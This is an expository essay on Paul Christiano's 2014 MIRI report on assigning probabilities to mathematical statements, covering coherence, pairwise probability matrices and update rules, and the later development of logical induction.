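# Christiano's "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics" and logical uncertainty

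## Why standard probability leaves no room for doubt about mathematics

*Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* is a technical report by Paul Christiano, published in June 2014 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. Christiano was then a student at UC Berkeley and a MIRI research associate. He examines how a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and computing power, could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as evidence comes in. According to the abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reprints, the main difficulty is relaxing the demands of logical consistency enough to suit such a reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updates. Christiano also discusses how observations of the physical world can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts.

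Why the demands need relaxing at all takes some explaining, because in ordinary uses of probability they do no harm.

### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a later MIRI paper on the same problem, gives two reasons why someone might know exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The output may depend on an input chosen by a hidden coin toss, or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, a calculation the person has not done.

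Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Uncertainty about the digit of π is an example, because one can resolve it by thinking, without observing anything. Uncertainty about how the coin fell is empirical, because no amount of thinking will resolve it and one has to look.

People handle uncertainty about mathematics fairly well. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, asked for the 10^100th digit of π, would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. They would do so although nothing about the digit is random. For a large number N that nobody has tested for divisibility, a reasonable probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Mathematicians also hold opinions about how likely a conjecture is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted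 it, and partial results shift those opinions. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for deciding how much to revise a probability on new evidence, but the conditions that the probabilities must meet before anyone applies it cause problems for mathematical claims.

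### What coherence asks for

In this literature, a sentence is a statement in a formal language, and a model is a mathematical structure in which each sentence is either true or false. A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold.

Now let P give every sentence a number from 0 to 1. In Yuan's formulation P is coherent if

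- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same probability;
- P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) for any sentences φ and ψ, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

Setting φ = ⊤ in the last condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. Any sentence provable from logic alone is equivalent to ⊤, so it has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0.

A theorem shows that these conditions are stronger than they look. Suppose P gives probability 1 to every sentence in a theory T. Then P is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over the models of T such that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Yuan tentatively credits the result to the logician Haim Gaifman.

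Given a distribution over models, the share of models in which a sentence is true obeys all three conditions. To show the converse, that any probabilities obeying the conditions come from a distribution over models, we can take the sentences one at a time. The first divides the possibilities in two, the next divides each of those in two, and so on. The additivity condition makes the weights on the finer pieces sum to the weights on the coarser ones. By the compactness theorem of logic, an endless list of true-or-false choices has a model so long as no finite part of it is contradictory, and so all the weight is on models.

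The theorem implies that a coherent reasoner who accepts PA can doubt only sentences that hold in some models of PA and fail in others. PA has many models besides the ordinary natural numbers, and if PA is consistent, the sentence "PA is consistent" holds in some models and fails in others. A coherent reasoner can therefore give it probability 0.7, and can discard the models in which it fails on coming to accept it. But the 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every model of PA, so the reasoner must give the correct digit probability 1.

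### From coherence to omniscience

The same conclusion follows from the three conditions without any talk of models. Suppose A implies B. Then B∧A is equivalent to A, so

P(B) = P(B∧A) + P(B∧¬A) = P(A) + P(B∧¬A).

The last term is never negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). This inequality holds whenever A implies B, even if nobody knows that it does.

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, a long enough calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic. Given those axioms, "1+1=2" implies every theorem, including φ. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the calculation proves ¬φ, and φ gets probability 0. Either way, a perfect Bayesian can't give φ a probability of 1/10, or any other value strictly between 0 and 1.

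Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A coherent reasoner has this property, so it can change its mind when it accepts a new axiom or sees the result of a coin flip, but never by working longer on a proof, because it was certain of the conclusion from the start.

No program can compute coherent probabilities for a theory as strong as PA. Suppose one could compute P(φ) to any desired precision, for some coherent P that gives the axioms of PA probability 1. We could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, building up a conjunction C whose probability stays above zero. For each new sentence φ, P(C∧φ) and P(C∧¬φ) add up to P(C), so at least one of them is positive. We would run the program at increasing precision until one of them was clearly above zero, then add φ or ¬φ to C accordingly. This procedure would eventually settle every sentence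 of arithmetic without contradicting itself or PA, because a contradiction would have probability 0. A computer could therefore list a consistent and complete extension of PA, which Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

A coherent assignment of probabilities can be computably approximable even if it is not computable. This means that a program can print an endless series of estimates for each sentence that converge to the coherent values, but without indicating when they are close. Whether a proposal meets at least this weaker standard is a central question in much of the later work.

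### The bookie who knows more logic

The usual defence of coherence is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In this argument, P(φ) is the price at which a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who prices φ at 60 cents and ¬φ at 50 cents will pay $1.10 for the two tickets together. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents. According to the argument, a rational reasoner's prices should never permit a set of bets with a guaranteed loss, which is called a Dutch book.

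The argument proves too much when applied to logical facts. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit of π is a 7, and a bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket and makes 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookie sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. Either way, the reasoner's loss is guaranteed in de Finetti's sense, since the digit has the same value in every possible state of affairs. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point, made in 1990, that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. A reasoner would therefore have to know every logical fact to be fully protected.

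It seems odd to call the losing side irrational, because the loss comes from a difference in computing power. Over a long run of digits, if one in ten is a 7, a bookie who can compute the digits makes 18 cents a digit on average, while a bookie who cannot compute them and finds no pattern makes nothing. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him, wanted a weaker standard that would allow for such differences. Logical induction later provided one by counting only bookies whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

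### Loosening the rules

I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950. He proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, under which Bayes' theorem can hold only approximately.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, raised this objection to the theory in 1967. He pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the bet is worth. Savage wanted a theory that took the effort of thinking into account and in which a reasoner without better evidence would judge a claim by how often similar claims are true. He had no procedure that met these requirements.

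Hacking's proposal, from the same year, was to suspend the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues group Christiano's 2014 report with it and object that both leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, when the reasoner only suspects a connection. This is a fair objection to Hacking's rule taken alone, since logical uncertainty matters only before the proof.

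Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that we cannot fill the gap by requiring a reasoner to respect all the *obvious* implications, proved or not, and excusing it from the rest. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously implies the next. Respecting each link means P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ), and so P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), even if it is far from obvious that A₁ implies Aₙ. Long proofs are mostly made of short, obvious steps, so the reasoner is not excused from hard theorems either.

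Yet dropping the rules altogether is no better, because a person could then give "it is sunny and windy" a higher probability than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo instead drop the assumption that a person has a single set of probabilities. Their agent has several coherent sets, each of which applies under particular conditions. For example, two people may both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it when a crossword asks for an English word ending in MT. On this account, the other has the information for writing an essay but not for solving the puzzle. As the agent's attention shifts, new obvious facts become available, and the agent can weigh up what to attend to next.

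Suppose Watson must solve a hard logic problem within seconds to stop a bomb from going off, and the answer is on a note within easy reach. It is reasonable for him to look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so it implies that he would gain nothing from the small effort of looking.

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz doubts that fragmentation is a good model of thinking. A poor chess player who walks into checkmate in two moves knows every relevant fact about how the pieces move, and can easily combine two or three of those facts, but not seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of do not explain that difference. Schwarz thinks the underlying problem is how to retrieve stored information in a usable form, and he is not sure that it has a simple general theory.

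### Keeping the ideal and approximating it

In the other line of work, coherence still describes where an unlimited reasoner would end up, and the question is which coherent assignment to aim at. This work starts with Gaifman's 1964 paper, which contributed the condition that the probability of "every number has property ψ" should be the limit of the probabilities of "0, 1, …, n all have ψ" as n grows. A reasoner who meets this condition can approach certainty about a universal law by checking instances. Gaifman studied the ideal case and did not address the limits of actual reasoners.

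Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues built on this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They wanted a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) that agrees with deductive logic where probabilities are 0 or 1, allows Bayesian learning from evidence and can confirm universal hypotheses. They also wanted it to be non-dogmatic, since no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. They proved that such priors exist, but only with a weaker form of non-dogmatism, because Gaifman's condition conflicts with giving every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

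Garrabrant and colleagues report that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that their prior has no computable approximation, meaning that no computable sequence of estimates converges to it. For arithmetic, the argument starts with a property ψ that a program can check and that every number has. PA proves each instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the generalisation also has probability 1, whether or not PA can prove it. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. A computable sequence of estimates converging to these probabilities would therefore give a formula of arithmetic that defines the set of true sentences, which Tarski showed is impossible.

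Demski's own prior, from *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), gives up Gaifman's condition instead. The paper builds logic into the prior because a general-purpose predictor, given the accepted sentences as strings of bits, doesn't interpret the bits as sentences and so keeps giving some probability to the negations of sentences already accepted. Demski's process repeatedly draws a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length), so shorter sentences are likelier. It keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept or follows from them. The process continues without end, and P(φ) is the probability that the kept sentences imply φ.

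Each run of this process produces a consistent and complete set of sentences, so the resulting P is coherent. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* notes that P is also computably approximable. Any consistent sentence might be the first one drawn, so every consistent sentence has positive probability, including false ones. For example, if the process starts from the axioms of PA, the sentence "PA is inconsistent" always keeps a small probability, however many proofs one checks without finding a contradiction.

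For a bounded reasoner, the more pressing problem is speed. Approximating Demski's prior requires searching for contradictions among ever larger sets of sentences, and there is no evident way to do this quickly or to perform even a rough Bayesian update in reasonable time. Christiano wanted to make both the approximation and the update tractable, and was willing to give up full coherence to do so.

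## How the report assigns and updates probabilities

### Storing pairs instead of possible worlds

A reasoner with finite memory can hold opinions about only finitely many sentences. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's note on work that he, Christiano and others did at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, starts from this point. Hahn imagines a mathematician who keeps a limited set of sentences in mind. The set includes the trivially true sentence ⊤ and the negation of every sentence in the set.

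Christiano's algorithm also works on a given set of sentences, φ₁ to φₙ. A commenter on the forum post *Logics for Mind-Building Should Have Computational Meaning* recommended it as "not merely computable but tractable". Tractability is hard to achieve even for a finite set, because n sentences have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values and a full probability distribution assigns a probability to each. For 100 sentences, that is about 10³⁰ probabilities. Logic rules out many of these combinations, but finding out which ones is the hard part.

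In section 2.4 of the report, Christiano uses a much smaller object, the pairwise probability matrix M. The entry in row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = P(φᵢ∧φⱼ).

Since φᵢ∧φᵢ is equivalent to φᵢ, the diagonal of M holds the probabilities of the individual sentences. For 100 sentences, M has 100² = 10,000 entries, but at most 5,050 distinct values because it is symmetric.

A reasoner can use the entries for pairs to record how sentences are related. After proving that φ₁ implies φ₂, it can set M₁₂ equal to M₁₁, because φ₁∧φ₂ is then true exactly when φ₁ is. After proving that φ₁ and φ₂ exclude each other, it can set M₁₂ to 0. M₁₂ doesn't have to take either value before the corresponding proof.

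### Which matrices pass

Some matrices could not have come from any probability distribution over truth values, and a reasoner would like to avoid at least the worst of these. Let xᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 only when both sentences are true, so Mᵢⱼ is its expected value. Now choose any real weights c₁, …, cₙ. Then

Σ cᵢcⱼMᵢⱼ = E[(c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ)²] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The right-hand side is the expected value of a square, so it can't be negative. A symmetric matrix for which this sum is never negative, whatever the weights, is positive semidefinite. Every coherent assignment of probabilities therefore produces a positive semidefinite M, as Christiano notes in section 2.4.2. A computer can test for the property in roughly n³ steps, which for a thousand sentences is about a billion, or around a second's work for a laptop.

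The converse fails, because many positive semidefinite matrices do not come from any coherent assignment. Small examples illustrate the kinds of incoherence the test can detect.

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to each of three sentences that it knows to be mutually exclusive. These probabilities add up to 1.5, when they should add up to at most 1. The matrix M for the three sentences has 1/2 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and it passes the test. The test detects the error only once we add a row and column for ⊤, a sentence that is always true. With weight 1 on ⊤ and −1 on each of the three sentences, the sum is 1 − 3 + 3/2 = −1/2, so the matrix fails.

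Even with ⊤ added, the test misses some mistakes. If P(φ₁) = 0.1 and P(φ₂) = 0.5, the reasoner can give φ₁∧φ₂ a probability of 0.2, twice that of φ₁ alone, and still pass. Mistakes about a single pair can be found by computing the probabilities of the pair's four combinations of truth values from M and checking that none is negative. Doing this for every pair takes only about n² steps.

Mistakes that involve three sentences are harder to see. Suppose that φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ each have probability 1/2 and that every pair has probability 1/8 of being true together. Each pair is consistent by itself, and the matrix passes the test even with ⊤ included. But at least two of any three truth values must agree, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs must add up to at least 1. Here each pair has probability 1/8 of being true together and 1/8 of being false together, so the three probabilities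 of agreement add up to only 3/4. No distribution over truth values has these probabilities. If all three pairs have the same probability of being true together, it must be at least 1/6.

### Where the numbers start

These conditions allow a wide range of starting probabilities. One suggestion, from the discussion of an earlier forum post, *Where Does Uncertainty Come From*, is to give a new mathematical statement 50% and then adjust for features of its form, on the ground that about as many statements of any form are false as true. In a list like Hahn's, which contains the negation of each of its sentences, exactly half the sentences are true, so 50% is at least right on average.

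The starting probabilities for pairs of sentences matter more than those for single sentences. If the reasoner starts by treating all its sentences as independent, with a probability of 1/4 that both sentences in any pair are true, then learning whether one sentence is true should not change its probabilities for the rest. Anything it can learn by analogy or from patterns therefore has to be in the starting correlations.

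A prior can be coherent and still be bad at the kind of generalisation that makes logical uncertainty useful. One example is Demski's prior, which builds up a theory from randomly drawn sentences. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* describes a reasoner with evidence that a property Q holds for 90% of the numbers in a range up to 10¹⁰⁰. It considers an arbitrary-looking number n in that range, the remainder when the whole part of 7^7^7^7 × π is divided by 10¹⁰⁰. Demski's prior gives Q(n) a probability of about 0.5, rather than the 0.9 one would expect. Q(n) and ¬Q(n) are almost equally long, so the random process is about equally likely to draw either one first, and the 90% figure hardly changes this.

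### Moving to the nearest matrix

Suppose that the reasoner learns that φ₁ is true. The ordinary rule gives φᵢ the new probability P(φᵢ∧φ₁)/P(φ₁), and both numbers are in M. But the new probability of the pair φᵢ∧φⱼ should be P(φᵢ∧φⱼ∧φ₁)/P(φ₁), and the reasoner has not stored probabilities for triples. Storing them would not solve the problem, because updating triples requires quadruples.

One way to fill the gap is to guess each triple's probability from the probabilities of its pairs. The natural guess comes from the maximum entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the stored numbers, because it adds as little information as possible to them. Finding this distribution for all n sentences at once seems intractable, but finding it for just φ₁, φᵢ and φⱼ is easy because it only requires solving a cubic equation. However, each triple is then solved separately,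 and it is unclear whether the results form a positive semidefinite matrix. The method also gives no answer for the three sentences whose pairs each have probability 1/8, because no distribution matches those numbers.

In section 2.4.3 Christiano takes a different route. A positive semidefinite matrix can always serve as the covariance matrix of a normal distribution, the bell curve in n dimensions. He treats M as the covariance matrix of a normal distribution with mean zero. This replaces the true-or-false variables with ones that can take any real value, but in exchange it gives a simple formula for how far apart two matrices are. The measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a new matrix M′ and an old one M it is

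D = ½ [ tr(M⁻¹M′) − n + ln(det M / det M′) ],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and det is the determinant. To update on φ₁, the reasoner moves to the nearest distribution in which φ₁ is certain.

In the barest version of the rule, we require M′₁₁ = 1 and leave every other entry free. Write rᵢ for the ordinary conditional probability Mᵢ₁/M₁₁. The nearest matrix is then

M′ᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ + rᵢrⱼ(1 − M₁₁).

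Relative entropy is not symmetric, but measuring it in either direction gives the same answer here. The new matrix is automatically positive semidefinite, and computing it takes about n² multiplications, which is few enough to repeat after every observation.

The results can be odd, however. For example, if two independent sentences φ₁ and φ₂ each have probability 1/2, then M₁₂ = 1/4 and r₂ = 1/2. After the reasoner learns φ₁, the probability of φ₂ should stay at 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. The entry for φ₁∧φ₂ becomes 0.5, which is correct, so the new matrix assigns different probabilities to φ₂ and φ₁∧φ₂ even though they are equivalent once φ₁ is known.

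A worse case is φ₂ = ¬φ₁. Here r₂ is 0, so φ₂ keeps its probability of 1/2 even after the reasoner has learned that it is false. This version can never lower the probability of any sentence, because it adds rᵢ²(1 − M₁₁) to each diagonal entry, and that amount is never negative. The problem arises because the variables have mean zero. Setting the variance of φ₁'s variable to 1 makes the variable typically about 1 in size, but it is as likely to be near −1 as near +1. Christiano remarks that this is not a familiar way to define updated probabilities.

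### A repair and its price

A repair came out of conversations at a MIRI workshop on logical uncertainty. It keeps the normal distribution but gives each variable its proper mean, P(φᵢ), and uses the ordinary covariances

Cᵢⱼ = P(φᵢ∧φⱼ) − P(φᵢ)P(φⱼ).

This is the maximum entropy distribution that has the stored probabilities, if we let the variables take values other than 0 and 1. Learning φ₁ now means setting its variable to exactly 1. By the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution, the new mean for φᵢ is

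P(φᵢ) + (Cᵢ₁/C₁₁)(1 − P(φ₁)) = P(φᵢ∧φ₁)/P(φ₁).

This is the ordinary conditional probability, so the independent sentence stays at 0.5 and the negation drops to 0. The new covariances are Cᵢⱼ − Cᵢ₁Cⱼ₁/C₁₁, and computing them again takes only about n² steps.

But the variances are wrong. A true-or-false variable with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2. Evidence that raises a sentence from very unlikely to even odds should therefore raise its variance, but conditioning a normal distribution never raises any variance. For example, suppose φ₂ has probability 0.01 and implies φ₁, which has probability 0.02. Learning that φ₁ is true correctly raises the probability of φ₂ to 0.5, so its variance should be 0.25. The normal distribution instead gives it a variance of about 0.005, as if the reasoner were nearly sure that the truth value of φ₂ was one half.

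After a second observation, the probabilities themselves can go wrong. Suppose that three sentences have probability 1/3 each and that every pair has a very small probability ε of being true together. If the reasoner learns φ₁ and then φ₂, the repaired rule gives φ₃ the probability

(−1 + 15ε)/(1 + 9ε),

which is about −0.98 when ε is 0.001. The arithmetic behind this is simple enough. The starting distribution is almost certain that the three variables add up to 1, since the variance of their sum is only 6ε. With two of them set to 1, the third has to be close to −1. Real truth values could never do this, but a normal variable has no floor at zero.

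One could restrict values to the range from 0 to 1 and use the nearest distribution that obeys the restriction, but the result then depends on the order of the observations. One could instead confine the variables to the sphere through all the corners of the cube of truth values. Variances can then rise, and once every other sentence is settled as true or false, the last one must also be 0 or 1. But these distributions are hard to compute with, and they probably don't satisfy the ordinary rule for conditional probability, which the repair had restored.

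Keeping real truth values throughout leads back to the maximum entropy distribution over all 2ⁿ combinations. This distribution has the same form as the Ising model of magnetism in physics. Conditioning it is easy, but computing the probability of a single sentence is hard because it requires a sum over all the combinations. The sum is easy when the direct connections between sentences form a tree, and there are good approximations for some other cases, but in general it is intractable. It seems that a method can't both keep real truth values and stay fast in general. Christiano's method stays fast because it gives up real truth values.

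### Larger matrices and sums of squares

The positive semidefinite test is the lowest level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, and higher levels recover some of the lost accuracy. The next level applies the same test to a larger matrix, which has a row for every pair φᵢ∧φⱼ as well as for every sentence, so its entries are the probabilities of conjunctions of up to four sentences.

This is enough to catch the three sentences at 1/2 with pairs at 1/8. Let

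q = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

Checking the possible truth values shows that q is 1 when all three sentences have the same truth value and 0 otherwise, so q² = q. Its expected value should be the probability that all three have the same truth value, but the stored numbers give 1 − 3/2 + 3/8 = −1/8. A square cannot have a negative expected value, so the larger matrix fails whatever probability the reasoner enters for all three being true. If the pair probability is unknown, the same calculation gives its correct minimum, 1/6.

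For 100 sentences, the larger matrix has 5,051 rows and about four million different entries, compared with 5,050 different entries in Christiano's. Each further level admits fewer impossible assignments but requires more computation. The level with a row for every possible conjunction is exact, but its matrix is exponentially large. At any fixed level, the amount of computation is polynomial in n.

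In probability logics built on this hierarchy, a user supplies bounds on some probabilities or expected values and asks whether a sum-of-squares argument of limited complexity can show that the bounds are inconsistent. A computer can decide this in polynomial time. It can also use partly observed examples without first building an explicit model of their distribution. The result is a range of permitted values, which always contains the true value if the inputs are right. Christiano's update instead gives a single number, which is more convenient for placing a bet but may be one that no distribution allows. Neither method discovers the logical relations among first-order sentences by itself, so someone has to prove, for example, that φ₁ implies φ₂ and enter the result.

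### Physical evidence for mathematical facts

Christiano then applies the framework to the epistemology of mathematics. MIRI described his aim as a broader look at how probabilistic reasoning bears on questions about knowledge, before he returned to the narrower problems of reflection and truth. His main claim is that we can understand a mathematical theory as latent structure, which we do not observe directly but can learn about because it constrains what we do observe.

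For example, let φ be the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, with probability 0.1, and let O be the claim that a calculator will display a 7 when asked for that digit. Suppose the calculator is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits. Then P(O) is 0.1 and P(O∧φ) is 0.099. When the reasoner sees the calculator display a 7, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of φ to 0.99, and even the simplest version of Christiano's rule raises it to about 0.98. O is about a physical object and φ is about a number, but both are sentences in the same matrix, and the update does not depend on the difference.

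Evidence can also change the probability of a general claim. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.5 to a conjecture about all numbers, and thinks a planned computer search has a 20% chance of finding a counterexample if the conjecture is false. If the search finds none, the conjecture's probability should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. A logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing about the conjecture from the search.

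*Where Does Uncertainty Come From* has a richer example, in which someone believes that a certain program probably plays the board game Go perfectly. The rules of Go determine the best move in any position, but it is usually far too hard for anyone to calculate. The program's choice of move is evidence about which move is best. If the move looks poor, it is also evidence that the program is not perfect, and it may change the person's opinion of other Go programs. A single observation shifts many mathematical beliefs at once, by amounts that depend on how they were already connected.

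Christiano also discusses how these ideas relate to general intelligence. The same forum post gives a reason to expect a connection by describing a predictor that must answer questions about a deterministic universe within a fixed time. The predictor has a complete description of the universe, so all its uncertainty is logical. A theorem might help, but the proof may be too long to find. The predictor could still do well with rules of thumb such as "if A and B are true, C is probably true", but it would need some way to acquire such rules and revise them when they fail.

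## From Christiano's report to logical induction

### How far the objection reaches

A pairwise matrix can represent a suspected implication as well as a proved one, so Garrabrant and colleagues are only half right when they object in *Logical Induction* that Christiano's report leaves open what to believe about an implication before anyone has proved it. Suppose P(φ₁) = 0.3 and P(φ₂) = 0.5, and the reasoner suspects that φ₁ implies φ₂. It can set P(φ₁∧φ₂) to 0.27, which makes φ₂ 90% likely given φ₁. If it later learns φ₁, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of φ₂ to 0.9, although nobody has proved the implication.

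The method gives no reason to choose 0.27. The conditions on the matrix allow any value from 0, at which the two sentences exclude each other, to 0.3, at which φ₁ is never true without φ₂, and the update rule only carries the chosen number forward. The forum post that proposed the repaired rule, *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, describes the stored pairs as a way to track *known* relationships between sentences. But a mathematician's suspicions often come from experience with similar claims, and a reasoner needs some way to learn from that experience to get a number from it.

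### The Benford test

In January 2015, seven months after Christiano's report, MIRI released *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a survey by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They reviewed the historical results and judged that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory.

Scott Garrabrant was already working on one with Abram Demski. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the two visited MIRI in August 2014 to discuss logical uncertainty with Christiano and three others. At some point they discussed what probability to assign to a very late digit being 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed what he called the Benford test. He says Christiano was present but doesn't credit him or his report with the idea.

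Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, about 30.1% begin with a 1. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is between 0 and log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301, so the law holds wherever those fractional parts are evenly spread. Garrabrant applied it to the fast-growing Ackermann function. Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, but Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, and there is no evident way to find its first digit. A reasoner passes the test if the probability it gives on day n to "Ack(n,n) begins with a 1" approaches 30.1% as n grows. More generally, if the truth values in a sequence of sentences look random to every sufficiently fast program, the reasoner's probabilities should approach the fraction of the sentences that are true.

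Using base rates for every claim would not be enough. From n = 4 onwards, Ack(n,n) always ends in a 3, because it is 3 less than a power of 2 that ends in a 6. A good reasoner should become nearly certain of the last digit while still giving a probability of about 30.1% that the first digit is 1. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) points out that part of the problem is working out which claims count as similar.

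### Two properties and one gambler

By March 2015 Garrabrant had an algorithm that passed the test, though he found it ugly. He then noticed that the probability it assigned to any single sentence might never converge. By contrast, the approximations to Demski's prior converge to coherent probabilities but use base rates poorly before then.

Coherence in the limit is a weak demand on its own. Suppose a program takes a very long time to run on the input 7. A reasoner could be certain that the output is 0 and also certain that it is 1, right up to the moment when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. In July 2015 Garrabrant defined a stronger condition, inductive coherence. It requires that, as n grows,

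- the probability of a contradiction goes to 0;
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each φₙ provably implies the next sentence in the sequence;
- the probabilities of three sentences add up to nearly 1 whenever it is provable that exactly one of the three is true.

The last two conditions apply to any sequence of sentences, or of triplets, that a program can write down quickly, even when the proofs are far too long for the reasoner to have found. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modification of Demski's prior is inductively coherent.

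MIRI presented these as two subproblems, one about logical relationships between claims and the other about frequencies among similar claims, and solving both at once was difficult. If an algorithm bases its probabilities for each sequence of claims on how often earlier claims in that sequence were true, there is no obvious reason for its probabilities for "begins with a 1", "begins with a 2" and so on to add up to 1. Nor is it obvious why an algorithm built around logical relationships would detect that 30.1% of the claims in a sequence are true.

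In February 2016, Garrabrant saw that both properties follow from a single condition. The condition is that no gambler who starts with limited wealth, sees the reasoner's probabilities every day and bets whenever he likes can win without limit. One kind of gambler can do so if the reasoner fails the Benford test, and another kind can if its probabilities are incoherent in the limit. Jessica Taylor suggested restricting the gamblers to continuous strategies, and the same day she and Garrabrant showed that there are probabilities no such gambler can beat. The group spent the next six months mostly cleaning up the theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a later, shorter version of the long paper.

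### The market

A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price Pₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day n. At that price, traders can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

A deductive process runs alongside the market, emitting theorems and never withdrawing any. In the standard example, by day n it has emitted every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

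A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, and its running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n. The order can depend on all prices so far, including the current day's, but only continuously. For example, a trader can't buy one share at every price below 10 cents and none at 10 cents or above, but it can reduce its purchase gradually from one share to none over an arbitrarily narrow range of prices.

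To measure a trader's success, we value its holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems emitted so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit.

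Suppose that the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the sentence is proved on day 10. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader is down by at most $4.50. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 100 the trader is up $50, and its gains grow without bound.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once "φ or ψ" has been proved, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

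The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. Unlike the standard Dutch book argument, it allows a reasoner to lose a finite amount to any trader, and an unlimited amount to traders who need more than polynomial time.

Now consider the sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", one for each day n. Each is quick to write down but takes far too long to check in practice. Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 5 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buy another. If one digit in ten is a 7, each share pays 10 cents on average, so the trader makes an average of 5 cents a share and exploits the market. This counts as exploitation even though the waits would be far longer than the age of the universe, because the criterion sets no deadline.

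### Finding prices that nobody can beat

Setting the prices is circular, because each day's orders depend on that day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place.

For a single trader, the map takes a set of trial prices and adds to each the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then cuts off the result at $0 and $1. If the map leaves a set of prices unchanged, those prices are a fixed point, and the trader doesn't want to trade at them, except perhaps to buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, neither of which can make a profit. For example, if a trader wants 0.1 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p dollars, the fixed point is 10 cents.

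A computer can't always write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the truth is. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

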